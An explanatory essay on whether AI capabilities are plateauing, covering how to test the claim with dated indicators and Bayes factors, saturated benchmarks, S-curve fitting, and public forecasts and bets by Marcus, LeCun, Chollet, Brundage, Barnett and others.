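# Signs of an AI capability plateau or of continued rapid progress: what was predicted, what happened, and how to plan by it

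## What a plateau would look like and what can test for it

An AI capability plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best AI systems gain abilities, either overall or on the kinds of work in question. People have argued about whether one is coming since around 2020, when researchers found that large language models (programs that learn to predict text, used to run chatbots) improve fairly regularly as developers give them more data and computing power. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, but they are patterns in past data and may not hold. Developers have relied on them heavily. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010.

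Views on what comes next fall into three broad camps. The stall view is that current methods have built-in limits and will stop short of general intelligence. The slow-progress view is that progress will continue, but hard-to-check work, missing abilities or slow adoption will hold it back for a decade or more. The rapid-progress view is that the trends will continue or steepen, and AI will match top experts within a few years. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and judged a stall, a slowdown, steady continuation and acceleration all plausible through 2030. They declined to assign probabilities to these outcomes.

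Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expected any pause in AI progress to be temporary, whether technical obstacles or impatient investors caused it. Policymakers might still mistake the pause for a plateau, take it as proof that earlier warnings were false, and relax just before progress resumed.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that AI has plateaued, or soon will, can mean at least four things:

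1. Capabilities stop improving altogether (a halt).
2. They keep improving, but more slowly than before (a slowdown).
3. They improve only on checkable tasks, meaning work whose result can be marked right or wrong quickly, such as a proof or a program with tests.
4. They improve, but the economy barely changes.

Published scenarios do not use "plateau" consistently. Hobbs and colleagues use it for a halt and treat a slowdown separately. In Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, "Plateau" is the title of a story in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications, though models are still getting smarter in 2026. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats the pace of capability separately from adoption, so fast technical progress with little economic effect is at least a coherent possibility.

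One observation can sink one of these claims and leave the others afloat. Take Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), in which a research group that tracks AI trends examined progress on four measures. Two of them come up in nearly every argument about the pace of AI:

- The time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley non-profit METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks.
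- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) so that people can compare models of different years. Its zero and its unit are arbitrary, so "twice the ECI" means nothing.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including both of these. Models that work through intermediate reasoning before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as models that do not. The speedup is strong evidence against a halt or a slowdown up to the spring of 2026, but it does not bear on the economy. It also does not weaken the claim about checkable tasks, because the three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can mark the answers and developers can train models on the marks. Epoch AI cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have seen the same speedup.

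If businesses doubled their income from AI next year, that would be evidence against the claim that AI has no economic effect, but AI capabilities could still have stopped improving. In the stall scenario of Hobbs and colleagues, firms keep spreading the AI they already have and building on it.

A claim that AI progress has halted also needs a start date. Someone who wrongly announced a halt in 2024 can announce another in 2027, and growth before 2027 won't refute the second claim.

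### What makes an observation a test

An indicator is an observation that someone names in advance, with a date and a rule, called the resolution criterion, for deciding whether it happened. An invented example is that by 31 December 2027 an AI system will keep the books of a fifty-person company for a full quarter with no human corrections, and an outside auditor will approve them. People who disagree about AI progress could still agree on whether that happened. "AI still lacks common sense" is not an indicator, because it has no date or resolution criterion.

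A date and a rule are not enough, though. The observation also has to be much likelier under one hypothesis than under its rival. The Bayes factor measures this: it is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out how it changes a person's odds. For rival hypotheses R and S and an observation E, the rule is:

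P(R | E) / P(S | E) = [P(R) / P(S)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | S)]

P(E | R) is the probability of E if R is true. The left side is the odds after seeing E, the first bracket is the odds before seeing E, and the second bracket is the Bayes factor.

Every number in this example is invented. A reader considers only the rapid-progress view (R) and the stall view (S), and gives R a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). In the coming year, a model might set a new top score on a benchmark where the best models already score close to the maximum. Or a model might succeed at a type of task that defenders of the stall view had said current methods could never do.

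| Event within the year | Chance under R | Chance under S | Bayes factor | Belief in R if it happens | Belief in R if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New top score on a nearly saturated benchmark | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% | 17% |
| Success on a task type that S ruled out | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% | 9% |

A new top score raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, or a probability of 23%. Success on the ruled-out task raises them to 0.25 × 20 = 5, or 83%. It would take 17 new top scores to match that one success, and they would have to be independent. They rarely are, because a single strong model can set half a dozen records on the day of its release.

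The second event is strong evidence mainly because its probability under the stall view is only 3%, so that figure has to be recorded beforehand. Otherwise, a defender of the stall view could decide after a success that it was fairly likely all along, which would shrink the Bayes factor towards 1. With the probabilities on paper, people who start from very different odds can still agree on how far the result should move them. A year without a success would be weaker evidence, favouring the stall view by a factor of only about 2.4, because the probability of success was at most 60% even under R.

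Comparing only rapid progress with a stall leaves out the slow-progress view. Suppose its defenders had given the ruled-out task a 40% chance of success. Success would then be strong evidence against a stall, but only weak evidence for rapid over slow progress, favouring it by a factor of 1.5.

Good indicators are scarce, and popular ones are often poor. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to produce questions whose answers would change their views of AI risk. It then compared these with the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among the questions due to resolve in 2030, the purpose-built ones were on average nine times more informative. The judges were only eight superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), and they were considering human extinction by 2100, so the figure does not carry over to plateaus,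 though the method does. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the questions that would most change sceptics' views concerned real demonstrations of harmful abilities, while those that would most change the worried group's views concerned progress in alignment research. An indicator that one side regards as decisive may therefore not change the other side's view.

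### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models' scores bunch together well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

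Their saturation index compares the gap in score between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected from a limited number of questions. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a 1,000-question test, the index is about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they class as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation.

That count is rough because it depends on how the formula treats test size. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, the formula treats 1,000 questions as about 32. With the full 1,000, the same two scores give an index of roughly 0.03, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

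On a nearly saturated benchmark, a new record may be luck, and scores may stop rising only because there are no points left to gain. Faulty questions can also make scores level off. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI reported that some of its automatic checks reject solutions that work.

### Exponentials and S-curves

If a measure instead has no obvious maximum and is climbing steeply, looking for the bend in the curve seldom works. We can see why from the formulas.

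Exponential growth follows y(t) = C·e^(kt), where C is the starting value and k the growth rate. The quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. An S-curve, in its commonest form the logistic, follows

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ the date of the bend. At the bend y has reached half of L, and from then on each period adds less than the one before. The speed of growth at any moment is k·y for the exponential and k·y·(1 − y/L) for the logistic, so the whole difference lies in the bracket. When y is at 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99. At 10% it is 0.90, and at the bend it is 0.5.

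If ability stands at 1 unit today, its growth rate under a ceiling of 100 differs by about 1% from its growth rate under a ceiling of 10,000. That difference is far smaller than the error in any measurement of AI. A year of steep growth is almost equally probable under either ceiling, so it is very weak evidence about which one is real, with a Bayes factor close to 1.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data from an S-curve determine its growth rate but reveal very little about its ceiling or when it will bend. The paper constructs S-curves that coincide exactly until halfway to their ceilings, so even perfect measurements before that point could not tell them apart. Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to place the bend close to the present. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed this way for decades. A July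 2020 paper forecast that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in all, but by September 2021 the true count was at least ten times higher.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that the bend had already happened, on 6 June 2025. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either an S-curve or an exponential, so they proposed a mechanism in which base models and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, the two multiply, and growth stays exponential only while new breakthroughs keep arriving. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that the next model did not follow the fitted curve. That rules out the June 2025 date, but the mechanism could still be right with a later bend.

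Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, but objects that this alone isn't enough to predict when. Understanding the underlying process can make a prediction possible. For example, an engineer who understood ramjets could have estimated their top speed. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate when a particular shortage, such as of chips, data or money, will start to limit progress.

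### Logarithmic and linear scales

Whether a trend seems to be slowing also depends on the axis. Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis but for equal multiples on a logarithmic axis, where exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line.

If time horizons in successive years were 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 hours (again invented), the line on a linear chart would steepen and then climb steadily at four hours a year, which nobody would call a plateau. On a logarithmic chart the line would start to flatten, because yearly growth drops from 100% to 50% and then 33%. Both readings are correct. The same numbers could pass a test based on hours gained and fail one based on doubling time, so an indicator has to specify which it uses.

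Some of the dispute over METR's data is about whether to fit a curve to the time horizons in hours or to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the hours, which gives the newest models, with the longest horizons, most of the influence. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms, so every doubling counts the same. Epoch AI also used logarithms, so its "acceleration" means that the doublings came faster, a much stronger claim than that each year added more minutes.

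Neither axis measures ability directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But models whose ability improves at a constant rate would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly and then appear to slow down.

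## The case that current methods will stall

People who expect current methods to stall argue that today's models lack something that more data and computing power will not supply. They rarely argue from performance trends, and they disagree about what is missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks it is a way of handling symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks it is knowledge of how the physical world behaves. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, thinks it is the ability to adapt to problems unlike those in the training data. All three have made claims that could be checked against later models.

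### Patterns without rules

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, is a technique for recognising patterns. He said it works well where rough answers will do but fails on rare cases that differ from the training examples. A Tesla in self-driving mode, for instance, failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. Given a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote that the person drank it and died.

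Marcus argued that scaling laws track how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding, and that they might stop holding. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and cited research in which larger models faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

He wanted hybrids that join neural networks to programs that manipulate symbols using explicit rules. The rule x = y + 2 works for every value of y, even values nobody has tried, but a system that has learned from examples may work only near those examples. His best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

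The essay gave no date for the wall and no rule for recognising it, and "perhaps already approaching" is compatible with almost any outcome. Marcus reviewed the essay two years later, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and thought it had held up. He would only soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. Even that slight edit would substantially change the forecast, from a halt in progress to uneven progress.

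### LeCun on the physical world

LeCun was more willing to name something a language model would never do. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described an object resting on a table that moves when the table is pushed. LeCun argued that no text spells this out, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large it grew. By 2023 OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering questions like the one LeCun himself had chosen. His broader view may survive, because a model that answers correctly in words may still be unable to act competently in a kitchen or a warehouse.

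He also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate e is 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer about a 0.005% chance, so a model would almost never complete long tasks correctly.

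The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models trained to reason often recover from a mistake by going back and trying something else. The growth of time horizons from minutes to hours is also hard to reconcile with the argument, unless e has been falling about as fast as the horizons have grown, in which case e is not much of a barrier.

LeCun made his clearest dated claim at Davos in January 2025, when he said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. That prediction comes due between January 2028 and January 2030. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how physical scenes develop. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made a similar prediction. Jessica Taylor,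 who collects and grades AI forecasts, lists it under 2035 in *2025 in AI predictions*.

### Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. Chollet designed his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to remove that advantage. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help much.

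For about five years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0%, and the far more capable GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computing. Chollet accepted that o3 was a real advance in adapting to new problems, but he did not consider it artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

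ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. The leading reasoning models scored in the low single digits. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests models on small video games without instructions. A model has to discover the controls, rules and goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a person. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. That figure may soon be out of date, since scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to 85% in eleven months.

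Chollet holds that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can come up with new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Low launch scores matter by that standard, but they are much weaker evidence of a stall. The designers look for puzzles that are hard for current models, so a low score at launch is almost certain. A version that stayed unsolved while developers worked on it would support the stall view. ARC-AGI-1 stayed unsolved as long as developers relied mainly on larger models, but that changed once they trained models to reason.

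### Five challenges for Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus answered with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, and offered to bet $100,000 against it. Adapting a list he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

1. watch a film and give an accurate account of what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
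2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification, or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries;
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that software can check.

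Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. Other experts soon joined in, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) put the pool at $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not reply. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three.

Marcus offered Musk another bet in April 2024, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, after Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Musk didn't take that bet either, and Taylor later graded his guess mostly false. In August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus objected in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that this was essentially the old prediction with a later date. He has a point about Musk, but Musk's forecasts were at the far end of the rapid-progress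 view, and someone who expected slower but steady progress would also have predicted their failure.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, did agree to a bet with Marcus. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can perform fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

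At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's place would need a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even. The money is a less reliable guide to what the two men believe, because both promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, and the result affects only the choice of charity. They also noted that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and did not imply that Marcus lacked it.

A panel that both sides accept will have broad discretion to judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This way, Brundage doesn't lose a task just because nobody attempted it. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine. The two sides left out physical tasks, including the one about the cook.

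The judges have not yet ruled. In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. Taylor thought that AI at the end of 2025 could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the tasks. In the table below, "disputed" means that a fair judge could rule either way on the evidence of late 2026.

| Task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain characters and twists | Disputed | Some models accept video as long as a film, but the bet sets no test for knowing when to laugh |
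| 2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions beyond the literal text | Disputed, probably met | Taylor thought this possible a year ago |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality without obvious hallucinations | Disputed | Marcus still counts making things up among AI's main failings; much depends on "obvious" |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Unmet | Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, though that is old evidence by now |
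| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Disputed | Software can look up every citation, but a single invented case fails the task |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or with a non-expert | Disputed | Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in early 2026; it passed most tests but had bugs |
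| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Unmet | Marcus named prize-worthy novels in September 2026 as something only the smartest people can do |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Unmet | Marcus counts it as unsolved, and the judges would have to settle what "Oscar-calibre" means |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Unmet | The strongest candidate, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, needed months of human guidance |
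| 10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check | Disputed, probably met | AI helped to produce a machine-checked proof on a far larger scale, but the bet specifies its own test |

Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win. Even if the judges gave him all six disputed tasks, he would need two of the other four. The video game task looks the most likely, given how fast models improved on ARC-AGI-2. AI would then still have to produce, almost entirely on its own and within thirteen months, a prize-worthy book in each genre, a prize-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery.

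The discovery task shows how much the wording matters. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce the Riemann proof, a candidate framework for quantum gravity and several other results. The article is enthusiastic, but it says human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had steered the work for months, and that nobody had yet drawn any new technique from the proof's 250,000 pages. The proof is important enough for the task, but it required more human involvement than the task allows and has not yet shifted a paradigm.

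Marcus had forecast something close to this. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (2025), he expected AI to be valuable to future Nobel laureates but doubted that it would conceive and carry out Nobel-winning work alone in the next few years.

The proof-conversion task is now easier than its wording in the table suggests. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the parties restricted it to proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics or need only limited further reading. The AI must convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model, worked with Lean, a system in which software checks every step of a proof. Translating someone else's paper is different because the AI must fill in whatever the author left to the reader. Still, it would be surprising if AI could do what Alpöge and Claude did but not come close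 on the conversion task.

In March 2025, Litt made his own bet that AI would not be able to write a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal within five years. He had conceded by August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year, a forecast dismissed as "pure fantasy". Nobody defined a world-class mathematician, so the forecast can't be graded strictly. But if Schmidt was wrong, it was by months, which makes his forecast much more accurate than the dismissal.

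Forecasters saw early on that Marcus's two wagers set very different standards for AI. They expected him to beat Miles Brundage but to be wrong about most of what he had told Musk AI could not do. In an early snapshot of the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 54 people together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would meet more than two of his five challenges from 2022 before 2030.

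A win for Marcus in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a stall. Eight out of ten is a hard target even if progress stays fast, and people who expect slow progress would also expect Brundage to miss it. If Brundage won, that would be strong evidence against both a stall and slow progress.

The same goes for a forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which Marcus published the day after the bet. He was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded this correct. But even Brundage had bet only that a system would solve eight by the end of 2027, so a score of four or fewer two years earlier was weak evidence against his view.

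### Two stalls that people announced

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Other outlets soon published similar stories about Google and Anthropic. Marcus thought the comments of industry insiders confirmed what he had predicted since 2022, and noted that talk of AI "hitting a wall" had spread to CNN and the *Wall Street Journal*.

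About six weeks after the first report, OpenAI announced o3 and its ARC-AGI-1 score. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a muted reception. The reports were probably right that making models larger was bringing smaller gains than before, but they were a bad guide to the pace of AI as a whole, because developers had found something other than model size to scale.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 set off another round of doubts about AI progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a PhD, but many users found it a modest improvement. Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment among several warning signs of an AI bubble. Another was a *New York Times* article, co-written by Schmidt, that called the timing of AGI uncertain only months after his forecast about mathematicians.

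GPT-5 fell further short of expectations than of the trend. The reception of a new model depends heavily on what its makers promised, and OpenAI had promised a lot. METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of more than two hours, the longest of any model it had tested at that point, and Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on most of its measures through the spring of 2026.

Marcus also suggested, with low confidence, that 2025 might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap across the board that the AI community would agree on. He thought there might instead be models that were very good wherever developers could produce high-quality artificial training data, and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. The reception of GPT-5 fits his first prediction fairly well. It is much harder to establish whether the gains elsewhere were so slight.

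### What Marcus's reply concedes

Marcus maintains that later progress has vindicated him. He had predicted a wall for pure scaling, meaning more data and computing for the same kind of model. He estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that scaling would be enough.

Marcus set out the argument more fully in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. The new reasoning models work for longer on each question, which is the kind of new technique the 2022 essay had argued would be necessary. He also saw a symbolic element in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During training, DeepSeek used fixed rules to mark some kinds of answer right or wrong, and the model learned from the marks.

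The evidence supports Marcus on pure scaling. GPT-4.5 disappointed, and GPT-4o had barely improved the ARC-AGI-1 score. His claim about symbols is weaker. DeepSeek used rules to grade answers in training, but the trained model is still a neural network producing text, without the built-in algebra he had called for. The Riemann proof supports him better, because it combined a neural network with Lean, which is a symbolic system.

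Marcus concedes that his essay did not anticipate how well a tool like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. The new techniques he cites in his defence arrived within three years, many of them from the companies he had criticised, and developers added them to the same sort of language model. If every new way of training counts as leaving "current methods" behind, current methods can stall repeatedly without AI slowing down, and the stall view would no longer be a prediction of a plateau. To predict one, its defenders would have to commit to a fixed list of methods (say, language models with reasoning training, tools and automatic checkers) and name tasks that this combination will not master by a given date.

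The reply does preserve a claim about how widely the gains apply. Marcus noticed early that reasoning models had improved most in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at almost everything. After OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind them could be a real step towards AGI or could have no generality at all. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods to tell which.

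By late November Marcus was leaning towards the second possibility. He pointed out that Lean comes with a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the Riemann proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison fits the checking software, which is as specialised as he describes, but it fits Claude less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess and people already use Claude for many other kinds of work.

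## The case that progress will continue but slowly

The slow-progress view also starts from Marcus's narrower claim that AI has improved most where software can check the answers. Its defenders think most of the remaining work is of a different kind, such as long projects with no clear right answer and jobs that people learn by doing.

### Why fast progress could still take decades

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued in late 2024 that AI was moving fast but had much further to go than people assumed. In *AI is Racing Forward*, on the blog Second Thoughts, he pointed out that people test AI on passing the bar exam, not on practising law, because an exam is easy to mark. Tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest to train AI on, so test scores overstate its abilities. Newman imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. People might expect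 it to win every other event too, even though it had never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate.

In early 2025 Newman added an argument about productivity, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI can do a share p of a job, and does that share s times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

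speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI can do half of a researcher's work. If it does that half ten times as fast, the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. If it does that half instantly, the researcher still gets through only twice as much. Making AI faster or cleverer at the tasks it already does soon adds little, and only increasing the share of the work it can do makes much difference. The slow-progress view is largely a bet that this share will rise slowly.

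Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought in 2025 that p was low mainly because models cannot learn on the job. An employee improves over months of practice and correction, but a model's abilities mostly stay fixed after training. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* betting on 2028 for an AI agent that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

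Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for exercises that trained models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that the exercises were pointless if models would soon pick up such skills by themselves, and that AGI was not imminent if they would not. The argument is weakened by the possibility that a company might pay for the exercises to have something to sell in the meantime. Some insiders were also more hopeful about models learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

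Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on adoption. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the much slower process in which organisations rearrange their work around those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they do not use the word to mean minor.

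Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Tamay Besiroglu made a related argument in a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They argued that the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and they expected very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

The adoption argument allows for very capable AI, so proofs of famous theorems hardly test it. The disagreement is over whether such AI would shorten delays in adoption. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing belief that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would transform the world very soon after it arrived. Newman, whose position is in between, thinks inertia and regulation could slow AI adoption in the wider economy without slowing AI development, since AI companies face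 few barriers to using their own tools.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version running to 2030, which would pay them three times what they risked. One person took each version, and Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 on each.

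AI had clearly achieved two of the seven by the 2026 deadline, which was enough for the pair to lose.

| Event | Status on 1 January 2026 | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Unclear: GPT-4 averaged 86% in 2023, but the rule covers each subject separately | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% does not show great competence |
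| One training run using over 10^30 calculations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear: companies seldom publish such costs | The trend already pointed to it |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met by July 2024 | Most of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Unclear: the rule requires a published score, and developers had moved on to other tests | Programs could pass the checks without being correct |
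| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 | Gold was perhaps easier than he had believed |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Not met | Probably right to doubt it |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met | Human drivers do this routinely, so the bar was lower than he thought |

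The MATH date comes from a short blog post, *AI's bewildering rate of change* (2024), but the two men had given up well before then. Barnett conceded in March 2023 because he thought he would very probably lose, and that any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December without giving a public reason. On the prediction market Manifold, under the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, Barnett explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed existing trends would make him lose unless progress slowed a lot.

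A result on the MATH test first shook Barnett's confidence. When he made the bet, the best score was about 7%, from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and people, including the test's creators, described the problems as hard. In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them for the first time. He later estimated that about 80% of them needed only standard methods. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but brought his forecast for AGI forward by only a few years. He thought the result showed that the test was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

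Anyone can call a test easy once AI has passed it. Barnett's explanation is more convincing than most because he gave it three and a half years before the deadline and anyone can read the problems. But a commenter pointed out that if existing models could already do much of MATH, they were more capable than people had thought, which was itself a reason to expect faster progress.

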